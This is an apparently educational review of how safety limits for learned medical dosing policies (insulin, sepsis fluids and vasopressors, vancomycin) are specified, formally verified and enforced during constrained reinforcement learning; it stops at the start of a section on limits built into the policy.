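# Safety constraints and formal verification for learned treatment policies

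## Learned treatment policies and what a safety guarantee says about them

Most long treatments consist of repeated decisions, because the patient's condition changes after each dose and the next dose has to suit the new condition. A treatment policy is a rule that maps the current information about a patient to the next treatment or dose. Hospitals have long used such rules as protocols and dosing tables. For a learned treatment policy, an optimisation program fits the rule to patient records or to a simulated patient. The result is often a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers what dose an unusual patient will get. Most research on learned treatment policies belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose effects come later.

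A learned treatment policy can perform well on average and still recommend an overdose for an unusual patient, so researchers try to set hard limits on the policy and prove that it stays within them. The usefulness of such a proof in patient care depends on the drug, how the policy was developed, and what the proof leaves out.

### Insulin, sepsis and vancomycin

People with type 1 diabetes have lost the ability to make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and must take it for life. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels over years and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, much sooner. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, glucose below about 70 mg/dL, which in severe cases leads to seizures or death. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm (the treatment policy) computes a dose, and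 a pump delivers it. The policy and the patient form a closed loop because each dose changes the state on which the next dose depends. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes two delays in this loop. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood, and rapid-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to reach its peak. An algorithm that keeps dosing because glucose has not yet fallen can easily give too much insulin.

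Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the body's own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and clinicians raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues the international guidelines, suggests giving patients in septic shock at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, about two litres for a 70 kg person, and recommends an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure. It also warns of harm from both under- and over-resuscitation. Too little treatment leaves organs short of blood. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* that surplus fluid collects in the tissues and can impair the oxygen delivery it was meant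 to restore. They also report that recent randomised trials in well-equipped hospitals found no difference in mortality between restrictive and liberal fluid strategies after the first resuscitation. There is therefore no agreed correct dose against which to check a learned policy.

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections with Gram-positive bacteria, including the resistant staphylococcus MRSA. The infection can survive if the concentration is too low, and the drug can injure the kidneys if it is too high. For serious MRSA infections, the 2020 American consensus guideline sets a 24-hour exposure target of 400 to 600, as summarised in *Evaluation of Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring Strategies*. Exposure here means the area under the concentration curve over 24 hours, divided by the lowest concentration that stops the bacterium growing. Reported rates of kidney injury vary widely.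 *Effects of AUC-Based Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring on AKI Incidence* gives about 10% of treated patients, based on earlier studies, while Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, cite 31.7% from clinical practice.

### One insulin decision

Suppose the sensor shows 180 mg/dL and the pump has to give a dose. The right amount depends on recent doses as well as the reading. If the pump gave 4 units half an hour ago, most of that insulin has yet to act and glucose is about to fall. If it gave none, glucose may well stay where it is.

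The *state* is the information the decision is based on, which here must include at least the glucose reading and the insulin still active. The *action* is the dose. Transition probabilities describe how likely each next state is, given the current state and dose. A *reward* is a number that scores the result. Together these make up a Markov decision process (MDP), provided that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy is a function from states to actions, and it is trained to maximize the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

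The proviso about the past fails easily with drugs. Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, found that most earlier RL work on glucose control treated the current reading as the whole state, so that the policy could not distinguish the two situations above. Their remedy adds a single number, the effect still present from all earlier doses:

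$e_t = \lambda e_{t-1} + a_{t-1}$

Here $a_{t-1}$ is the previous dose and λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the older effect that remains after each time step. With λ = 0.5, a dose of 4 units followed by nothing counts as 4, then 2, then 1 at the next three decisions. The formula assumes that doses add up and fade at a constant rate. It leaves out the delay before insulin begins to act, which Basu and colleagues identify as a separate problem and do not address.

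Their reward subtracts 100 points and ends the episode when glucose leaves the band from 70 to 200 mg/dL. It also includes small penalties for drifting towards either edge and a penalty for the insulin used. However, an optimiser will incur the 100-point penalty if it gains enough reward elsewhere. For this reason, Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that a clinical prohibition should not exist only as a large negative reward.

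The remaining part of the MDP, the transition part, represents the patient's body. This is the patient model, whether it consists of equations or a table of probabilities, and both training and proof depend on it.

### Learning without experimenting on patients

Standard RL learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions according to their results. It could learn that a dose is dangerous only by giving it, probably many times. Zhao notes that healthcare RL mostly learns from fixed records for this reason. Developers have found three ways to avoid the problem, and each leaves a different weakness in the policy.

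A policy can give any number of overdoses in a simulator without harming a patient. Basu and colleagues used an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients, and trained a policy for one randomly chosen virtual patient. A policy trained this way adapts to the equations, including any inaccuracies in how they model a real body.

Past records come from real patients, but they show only what clinicians chose to do. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a public benchmark that other researchers derived from about 17,000 sepsis patients in intensive care. Each state groups similar patients by their vital signs, laboratory values and demographic data, each action combines a level of fluid with a level of vasopressor, and the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The records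 thus become a patient model, a table of estimated probabilities. The sickest patients get the most aggressive treatment, for reasons that the records capture only in part, so a helpful drug can look harmful because dying patients received it. There are also few records of treatments that clinicians seldom chose, so estimates of their effects are the least reliable, yet a policy may still recommend them.

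The third route is to copy a controller that already exists. In behavioural cloning, a network learns from examples to give the same dose as its teacher in the same state. Sirman and colleagues trained their vancomycin network this way, on the doses that a hand-written rule gave to 50 simulated patients every 12 hours for 24 days. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer copy, AIDANET, a network that does the work of an established insulin algorithm in 11 kilobytes of storage instead of about 3,500. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its small doses lay within 0.0317 units of the original's, but this figure doesn't show how far the other 1% strayed. Copying also keeps the teacher's faults, and small errors can add up because, as Gross points out, a clone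 that drifts into states its teacher never visited has no examples to follow.

### Proof compared with testing

The usual way to check a policy is to run it on many cases. If it picks an acceptable dose in all of 10,000 randomly drawn test states, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 in 10,000. An insulin controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a failure rate just under that bound would still mean a bad dose about every twelve days. More tests lower the bound but never bring it to zero. The bound also assumes that the test states resemble the states the policy will meet in use, which is hard to ensure in a closed loop because the policy's own doses help determine which states come up. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) argue for going beyond testing for both reasons in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

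Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a stated requirement in all cases covered. Software usually computes or checks the proof. To check a single dosing decision, the user gives a proof-searching program, called a verifier, the network, a range of inputs and a range of forbidden doses. The verifier may prove that no input in the range leads to a forbidden dose, find an input that does (a counterexample), or stop without an answer. Developers can use a counterexample to repair the policy.

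A verifier is *sound* if it never reports that a requirement is met when it is not. It is *complete* if, given enough time and memory, it always proves a requirement that holds. Patients depend on soundness. Incompleteness is a problem for the developer, because the verifier may fail to prove that a good policy meets the requirement, but it does not lead the verifier to approve a bad policy.

Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. Suppose the largest dose a network gives over some range of inputs is 4.6 units, and the limit is 5. Computing that maximum exactly can take a very long time, so the verifier computes a guaranteed upper bound, which is faster to compute. A bound of 4.9 proves that the limit holds. A bound of 5.3 is inconclusive, and the verifier then usually splits the input range into smaller pieces and bounds each one separately. In the worst case, the number of pieces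 grows exponentially.

### What to ask of a guarantee

"All cases covered" is the phrase to look at in any claim of this kind. It breaks down into questions that a reader can put to the paper or to the manufacturer:

- Which inputs does the guarantee cover?
- Which patients?
- What length of time: one decision, a day, or any number of doses?
- Which patient model stands in for the body?
- What does it assume without proof? The usual candidates are the sensor, any learned predictor that supplies an input, the software, and people doing what the model supposes they do.

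The same questions apply to limits that developers build in during training and to shields. Developers can set such a limit with, for instance, a constrained MDP, which caps an expected total cost. A shield is a run-time component that replaces doses it classifies as unsafe.

The vancomycin proof is a useful example because Sirman and colleagues state their assumptions. They prove that the drug's concentration never rises above a chosen safe limit. The proof covers temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 years, weights from 50 to 100 kg, and starting concentrations no higher than the limit. It does not cover a patient who weighs 45 kg or has a fever of 40.5 °C. Whoever runs the verifier also enters values for how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and for the volume it spreads through, so the result applies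 only to a patient with those values. The proof extends to any number of doses, as long as the interval between them is at least the time a dose takes to reach its peak.

The theorem's patient model does not match hospital practice, and rechecking the proof would not reveal the mismatch. The model treats the body as one well-mixed volume and assumes the patient swallows the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

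The proof also assumes that the network receives the true concentration at every dose, whereas a real controller would have a measurement or an estimate. The solver Marabou checks the network, and the proof assistant Rocq checks the rest of the argument, taking Marabou's result as an axiom. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the solver could invalidate the whole proof. They did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. The requirement sets only an upper limit, so a network that always gave doses close to zero would satisfy it.

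The length of time a guarantee covers needs particular scrutiny, because a guarantee about one decision is easily mistaken for a guarantee about the whole course of treatment. In the earlier insulin formula with λ = 0.5, a policy proven never to exceed 5 units in a single dose may still give 5 units at every step. Active insulin then rises from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75 units and approaches 10, even though every dose is within the limit.

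Learned predictors are easy to overlook too. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe an insulin system that uses a neural network to detect meals, so users do not have to announce them. The network detected 83.3% of meals, with an average delay of 25.9 minutes. A proof that relies on the controller being notified of each meal immediately would not cover the one meal in six that the network misses, or the time before detection for most of the others.

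Whether people follow the policy matters most when it only gives advice. An insulin pump acts by itself for much of the day, though most current systems still rely on the user to announce meals. A sepsis policy would more likely recommend a dose that a clinician accepts, changes or ignores. Nguyen and colleagues want clinicians to keep that role because most of the evidence for learned fluid policies is still retrospective. Zhao argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require stronger evidence, which puts the pump under the stricter standard. But when a policy only advises, the treatment depends on both the policy and the clinician, so a proof about the policy alone does not describe the treatment.

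It would be rash to rely on the clinician to catch an absurd dose, though the clinician may do so. In a hospital trial of an insulin adviser for type 2 diabetes, which Rodrigues and colleagues review, physicians adopted 98.9% of the recommendations. The advice was good, and glucose control was no worse than under senior endocrinologists. But such a high acceptance rate is little evidence of how the same physicians would have responded to a bad recommendation, and a safety case that relies on their review needs evidence of that.

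## Turning clinical harm into a requirement that can be checked

A verifier can only check a requirement written as a formula. To write "do not cause severe low blood sugar" as a formula, someone has to decide what glucose level counts as severe, how long it may last, and whether the limit applies to every patient or to patients on average. These choices come before any proof and largely determine how useful the proof is.

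### Glucose thresholds

Diabetes specialists call hypoglycaemia "severe" only when the person needs someone else's help to recover, whatever their glucose reading. An insulin pump can't observe that, so developers use a glucose level instead. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) uses 54, 70 and 180 mg/dL as its main thresholds. Readings from 54 to 69 are level 1 hypoglycaemia. According to the *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices*, patients in this range should act to prevent a further fall even if they feel well. Readings below 54 are level 2, and the patient needs carbohydrate promptly. Readings above 180 are too high.

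The association also sets goals for the time spent in each glucose range. Most adults should spend more than 70% of the time between 70 and 180, less than 25% above 180, less than 4% below 70 and less than 1% below 54. Older adults should spend less than 1% of the time below 70, but may spend up to half of it above 180. Each group therefore needs its own requirement.

Taking limits from a hospital's own rules can be risky. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* covers 73 hospitals that list a low-glucose limit for urgently calling a physician. Fifty-one set it below 54, including 18 that set it at 45 or lower. A developer who copied one of those limits would be proving that the policy meets a much weaker requirement than the guideline's.

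### Five forms of limit

Suppose a policy treats 1,000 patients for a day. Fifty of them spend 20% of the day, almost five hours, with glucose below 54 mg/dL, and the other 950 never fall below that level. The average is 50 × 20% ÷ 1,000 = 1%, so the policy meets a 1% limit on the average.

Let $x_t$ be the glucose reading at step t, $a_t$ the dose, and T = 288 the number of five-minute steps in a day. The share of the day that a patient spends below 54 is

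$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[x_t < 54]$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a low reading and 0 otherwise. The table applies five possible limits to the 1,000 patients.

| Limit on | Notation | Result for the 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Each dose | $a_t \le 5$ units, for every t | May pass |
| Each state | $x_t \ge 54$, for every t | Fails |
| A trajectory | $L \le 0.01$, for every patient | Fails |
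| A probability | $P(x_t < 54 \text{ for some } t) \le 0.01$ | Fails, at 5% |
| An average | $E[L] \le 0.01$ | Passes |

The limit on each dose is the easiest to prove because the verifier needs only the network. It is also the least closely tied to the harm, since all fifty patients may have had low blood sugar on doses under 5 units. Proving the other limits also requires a patient model.

The state and trajectory limits are hard constraints. One low reading in one patient breaks the state limit. The trajectory limit applies to each patient separately and allows two low readings a day but not three. The probability limit counts patients and ignores how long each one was low. The policy violates it here only because the threshold is 1%; a 5% threshold would allow all fifty patients.

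An average can also hide large differences in harm between identical patients. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem in which an action adds one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time it is taken. Under a hard limit of 5 units of damage, the best policy takes the action five times and stops. Under a limit of 5 on average damage, the paper's optimal policy takes the action with probability 5/6 each time and otherwise stops. Its mean damage is 5, but about 13% of runs end with more than 10.

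A constraint's name does not show which form a study used. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses "state constraint" for a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is an average. The constraint also discounts later visits. With a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, an hour of low glucose at the end of a day counts about 6% as much as an hour at the start. If the day starts in the morning, the hours when the patient is asleep and least likely to notice low glucose get the least weight.

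A strict enough average limit does imply a probability limit, because the chance of at least one low reading cannot exceed the expected number of low readings:

$P(x_t < 54 \text{ for some } t) \le E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[x_t < 54]\right]$

Keeping the expected number of low readings under 0.01 a day is enough to keep the daily probability of any low reading under 1%. This limit is 288 times stricter than allowing low readings for an average of 1% of the day, and stricter than it needs to be. If one patient in 500 has ten low readings in a day and the rest have none, the probability is only 0.2%, but the expected number is 0.02, so the policy fails the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that, with a suitable cost function, meeting the limit on the average guarantees meeting the limit on the probability, but the two limits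 are not equivalent.

Average limits are still popular. An expected cost has the same mathematical structure as an expected reward, so standard algorithms need little change, and Wachi and colleagues note that limits which must hold with probability 1 usually reduce reward. Zhao warns that an expected limit may not be enough when violations are rare but severe, as in the case of the fifty patients.

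### Writing the requirement in temporal logic

Many clinical rules depend on order and timing. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. Signal temporal logic is the version for measured quantities such as glucose, and its formulas combine comparisons like x ≥ 54 with operators for time.

The operator *always*, written G, requires a condition to hold throughout an interval. "Glucose must not fall below 54 mg/dL in the next 24 hours" becomes

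$G_{[0,24h]}\,(x \ge 54)$

which is the limit on each state from the table.

The operator *until*, written U, requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another becomes true. Take the instruction "give no insulin until glucose is back to 100 mg/dL, which must happen within two hours":

$(a = 0)\; U_{[0,2h]}\; (x \ge 100)$

This formula fails if glucose has not recovered after two hours, even if the pump has given nothing. It therefore constrains the patient's body as well as the pump, and a developer who wants a rule about the pump alone has to drop the deadline and the recovery requirement. Gross uses the same operator for sepsis, in a probabilistic logic, to ask how likely a patient is to survive without ever entering a state of severe organ failure.

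Signal temporal logic also gives a margin. For the *always* formula, the margin is the lowest reading minus 54, so a day with a minimum of 58 passes by 4 mg/dL. The margin doesn't measure duration, so one reading of 50 and a whole night at 50 both score −4.

Duration matters because the diabetes goals concern total time. *A Logic-Based Learning Approach to Explore Diabetes Patient Behaviors* (2019) writes the rule "always between 70 and 180" as a formula, but a patient who spends 20% of the day above 180 breaks that rule while meeting the association's goal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator C that totals the time for which a condition holds. The 4% goal becomes

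$\neg C^{\,0.04T}_{[0,T]}\,(x < 70)$

meaning that glucose is not below 70 for 4% of the day or more. In one of their simulated days, glucose rose above 180 three times, for 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The goal allows 360 minutes. The first two episodes total 300, and the monitoring program detected the violation at about 20:55, during the third.

The length of the window matters as much as the percentage. Chen and colleagues apply the goals to 24 hours, but the American Diabetes Association assesses them over 10 to 14 days of sensor data. One per cent of 14 days is just over three hours, so a patient could spend three hours below 54 in a single night and still meet the goal. *Signal Convolution Logic* (2018) proposes that an insulin system keep glucose at 70 or above for at least 95% of the day, which still allows 72 minutes below 70 in one stretch. Limiting the length of a single episode requires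 a separate formula.

### Scenario tests of the AI Clinician

Sepsis has no comparable set of agreed numbers, so the requirements have to come from experts. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, developed such requirements for the AI Clinician, a policy trained on intensive-care records to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses. They began with a hazard analysis, a systematic list of the ways a system could harm a patient. Clinicians considered too much and too little of each drug and settled on four scenarios over several rounds. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure and CVP is central venous pressure, a rough indicator of how much fluid is in the circulation, both in mm Hg.

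| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decision points with this condition | Share where clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| MAP above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| MAP at most 55, CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

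Festor and colleagues then compared the clinicians' recorded decisions with the policy's recommendations at 984,269 decision points. Clinicians made one of the unsafe decisions 21,489 times and the AI Clinician 20,079 times. The policy did better in three scenarios, and the difference was not statistically significant in the third scenario in the table. Because there is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, the researchers repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs.

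Next they changed the reward, a technique called reward reshaping. The original reward depended on survival at 90 days. They added a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, chosen by trial and error, and retrained the policy. The new policy made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12% fewer than the clinicians. Much of that difference existed before retraining, and the penalty removed only 1,150 unsafe recommendations, less than 6% of the original policy's total. Other rewards can outweigh this penalty, as they can the 100-point insulin penalty. All four scenarios depend only on current measurements and the proposed dose, so a run-time check could have blocked all 18,929 remaining unsafe recommendations.

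The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, partly because the new score includes the penalties. Festor and colleagues conclude that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly. However, they estimated the value from old records and did not assess whether patients fared worse after the decisions labelled unsafe.

### Inferring limits from what clinicians do

Expert rules take time to write, and a fixed threshold ignores differences between patients. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the limits from treatment records, assuming that clinicians already respect them. If clinicians consistently avoid a course of treatment that would have earned more reward, the method infers that the course breaks an unstated limit.

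Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, applied this to sepsis. They trained a model to predict the clinician's next dose and the patient's next state. They then gave it a very high target reward and had it generate treatment courses, expecting that any course that beat the experts would break some unwritten rule. A second network learned to assign a low cost to the clinicians' courses and a high cost to the generated ones. Finally, they trained a policy to maximise reward while keeping the expected total of this learned cost under a limit, so the limit again applies to an average.

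An unconstrained baseline policy recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 µg/kg/min in 7.44% of decisions, compared with 2.27% for physicians. With the learned cost, the share fell to zero. A hand-written cost also brought it to zero, but only because that policy never recommended any vasopressor. Fang and colleagues call the hand-written version overly conservative and their own appropriate. Their description of their own version is too favorable, because even patients in the deepest shock were given at most 0.11 µg/kg/min, near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range they consider typical.

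A larger objection is that the method copies clinicians' habits and errors along with their knowledge. Fang and colleagues used MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database in which Festor and colleagues found that clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated about half the time. Constraints inferred from those records would tend to allow non-treatment, and may forbid treatments that are right but rare. In support of their method, Fang and colleagues report that mortality rises with the learned cost. But the sickest patients die more often whatever their doctors do, so a cost that only measured severity of illness would produce the same pattern.

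The learned cost is also a neural network, so a clinician could not tell from a proof that a policy satisfies it which doses are ruled out. The method seems better suited to suggesting explicit rules, which clinicians could then accept, correct or reject.

### How requirements go wrong

Central venous pressure is a poor proxy for fluid status, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, but the records contained no better measure. If clinicians review the flagged cases and can justify many of them, the proxy is a bad one. Clinicians more often left low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well, so some may have tolerated it deliberately. The records probably also included some dying patients whose treatment had stopped. Reviewers should also check injured patients whom the rule did not flag, because a proxy can miss harm too.

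Two limits conflict when some policy satisfies each one alone but none satisfies both. For example, enough insulin to keep glucose under 180 mg/dL after a large meal may push it below 70 a few hours later. Relaxing one limit does not automatically protect the other. *Personalized Hemoglobin A1c Shows Better Correlation with Mean Glucose* describes 64 young Ugandans with type 1 diabetes whose glucose averaged 257 mg/dL, yet 42% of them spent at least 1% of the time below 54. A developer has to rank the limits, for instance by making 54 a hard constraint and allowing some time above 180, as the diabetes goals do.

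Some safety limits are impossible for any treatment to meet. If a patient arrives with a glucose of 50, a requirement that glucose always stay at or above 54 is violated at the first reading, before the policy has done anything. In Gross's sepsis model, more than half of patients reach low blood pressure under every possible policy. Every policy, even the most cautious, has a counterexample to an impossible limit, so it makes sense to check whether a policy that gives no insulin also fails before blaming the network. The remedy is to restrict the starting states or to limit only the harm that the treatment adds.

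If the requirements omit a harm, verification won't produce a counterexample showing it, and the proof will still succeed. One way to find omissions is to look for absurd policies that pass. Near-zero doses would pass the vancomycin requirement, a pump that never gives insulin passes a lower limit on glucose, and the policy that withheld all vasopressors satisfied its hand-written cost. Clinicians are needed to find less obvious omissions. The four sepsis scenarios flag untreated low blood pressure only below 55, although the guideline target is 65, and Festor and colleagues name other hazards they did not include, such as rapid fluid infusions for patients with heart failure. The requirements should also cover learned predictors, because one that forecasts higher glucose after more insulin could mislead a policy that meets every dose limit.

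## Constraining the policy while it is being optimised

Once a developer has written the requirement, it has to enter the training. Most research does this with a constrained MDP, in which each step earns a reward r and also incurs a cost c, for instance 1 for a glucose reading below 54 mg/dL and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

$\max_\pi \; E_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$

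Here γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1, and d is the limit. The first expectation is the policy's expected reward, J_R(π), and the second is its expected cost, J_C(π). A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out that linear programming finds the exact optimum for a small table of states with known transition probabilities. There is no equivalent exact method for neural-network policies, so developers use approximate ones.

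### Two treatments and a limit

Suppose each patient gets one treatment. Treatment A has an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 0.5. Treatment B has an expected reward of 6 and no cost. The policy's expected cost must not exceed 0.1. If the policy gives A with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 0.5p, so p can be at most 0.2. The optimal policy therefore gives A to one patient in five, on average, and has an expected reward of 6.8.

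If the cost is 1 for an episode of severe hypoglycaemia and 0 otherwise, then out of 1,000 patients, 200 get A and about 100 of those have an episode. The average cost is 0.1, so the policy meets its constraint exactly. But each patient given A has a 50% risk of an episode, five times the limit, and the policy chooses those patients at random. A hard constraint of 0.1 on each treatment decision would leave only B, with a reward of 6. Limiting only the average cost gains 0.8 in reward by allowing harm to be concentrated in the patients given A.

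### Fixed penalties

The simplest way to handle the cost is to subtract it from the reward and maximise r − μc for a fixed penalty μ. In the example, A then scores 10 − 0.5μ and B scores 6, so the two tie at μ = 8. Any smaller μ gives every patient A, and any larger μ gives every patient B. At exactly 8, every mixture of the two scores the same, so nothing directs the optimiser to one in five. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem extends beyond tiny examples, to a class of constrained problems whose optimum no fixed weighting of reward and cost can produce.

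In practice, finding any workable μ is difficult. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, it violated the safety constraint heavily, and with 5 it never learned to earn any reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) limited the average motor torque of six simulated robots to 25%. A coefficient of 0.1 brought one walking robot down to 13.6% but left a swimming robot at 32.8%. On a humanoid robot, a coefficient of 100 gave 30.5%, slightly more than the 28.6% with no penalty, while the reward fell from 617 to 119. A very large penalty is therefore not a safe default, since it can spoil the learning without reducing the harm.

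A developer can instead penalise only the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit. The score in the example becomes 6 + 4p − κ·max(0, 0.5p − 0.1), and for any κ above 8 it peaks at p = 0.2, the right answer. But the developer does not know the threshold of 8 beforehand and has to estimate the average cost accurately throughout training. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) object that such penalties start only after the policy has crossed the limit, which makes training unstable near it. They instead add a small incentive for staying below the limit and turn it smoothly into a penalty.

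### A multiplier that changes during training

Lagrangian methods adjust μ automatically. They work with the function

$L(\pi,\mu) = J_R(\pi) - \mu\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$

and alternate between two steps. The first improves the policy for the current μ. The second changes μ according to how far the cost is from the limit, with step size η:

$\mu \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \mu + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\right)$

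*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation. The multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while the policy is under it.

In the two-treatment example, if μ starts at 0 and η = 1, everybody gets A at first, the cost is 0.5, and μ rises by 0.4 per update. It takes 20 updates to reach 8, and all 20 policies have a cost five times the limit. After that, μ moves back and forth around 8. From 7.95, one round of A raises it to 8.35, and four rounds of B bring it back to 7.95. One round in five uses A, so the average over many rounds is correct. But the policy the developer saves at the end gives A either to everybody or to nobody. A neural network changes its probabilities gradually and so won't jump like this, but the tie at 8 remains and the policy can keep cycling around the optimum.

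Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average meets the limit if the multiplier keeps changing while the policy is in use. This can work for robots that must divide their time between two areas. In a clinic, it would mean periods in which every patient gets A, followed by periods that offset their effect on the average.

Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a policy that meets the limit if μ changes much more slowly than the policy. Their proof assumes that every local minimum of the cost is within the limit, so that gradually reducing the cost never gets stuck above the limit. This assumption is hard to check for a neural network. The theorem also describes only the eventual result of training, and real training stops earlier. Three of their six robots finished slightly over the 25% limit, the worst at 26.7%.

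The delay in the multiplier also causes trouble during training. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tests, a Lagrangian method kept the four-legged robot roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update. The cost then spiked because the multiplier was still too low for the new behaviour. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could cut their reward substantially. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the multiplier as a controller that must hold the cost at a set point, and uses methods from control engineering to damp the swings.

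### Limiting each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every policy during training close to the limit, and not only the last one. Starting from the current policy π_k, each update solves

$\max_\pi E[A_R(s,a)] \;\; \text{s.t.} \;\; J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{E[A_C(s,a)]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \;\; \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$

The advantage A_R(s,a) is the extra reward from taking action a in state s compared with what π_k earns from that state on average, and A_C is the same for cost. The first condition uses data from the old policy to predict the new policy's cost. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the prediction is reliable only for similar policies. The policies it allows form the trust region, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between the two policies' action probabilities.

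If an update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$

where ε is the size of the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. Even this exact version allows the policy to exceed the limit, and the allowance can be enormous. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, that makes 140, yet a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every single step has a discounted total of only 100. The bound explains why small steps help, but with ordinary settings it may rule out nothing.

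Neural-network training weakens the guarantee further. In practice, CPO replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations, estimates both from samples, and then shortens the step until the estimated constraint holds. If a bad step still takes the policy over the limit and no permitted step brings it back, the next update only reduces cost, without regard to reward. Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin for these errors by including in the cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. Costs then stayed near the limit in all their test tasks. However, *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reports that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit with high overshoot, because its cost estimates are noisy and the constraint has no effect until the policy has almost reached the limit.

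*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. The first takes the best step for reward and ignores the cost. The second moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. In the two-treatment example, the first step might raise the share of A from 15% to 30%, and the projection would reduce it to 20%. This makes it easier to recover from a policy that already breaks the limit, though the guaranteed bound loosens as the violation grows. Across four simulated control tasks, the method averaged about 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. It uses the same straight-line approximations as CPO, so it projects onto an estimate of the permitted set.

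All of these methods limit an average. To limit each course of treatment, a developer can add a running total of the limited quantity to the state. An insulin policy with a daily allowance of 14 minutes below 54 mg/dL would receive the number of minutes already used, and could dose more cautiously when few were left. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that an infinite penalty on every course that exceeds its allowance is equivalent to requiring all courses to comply. Training with a neural network needs finite penalties, so a high enough reward can again outweigh a violation.

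### Limits built into the policy

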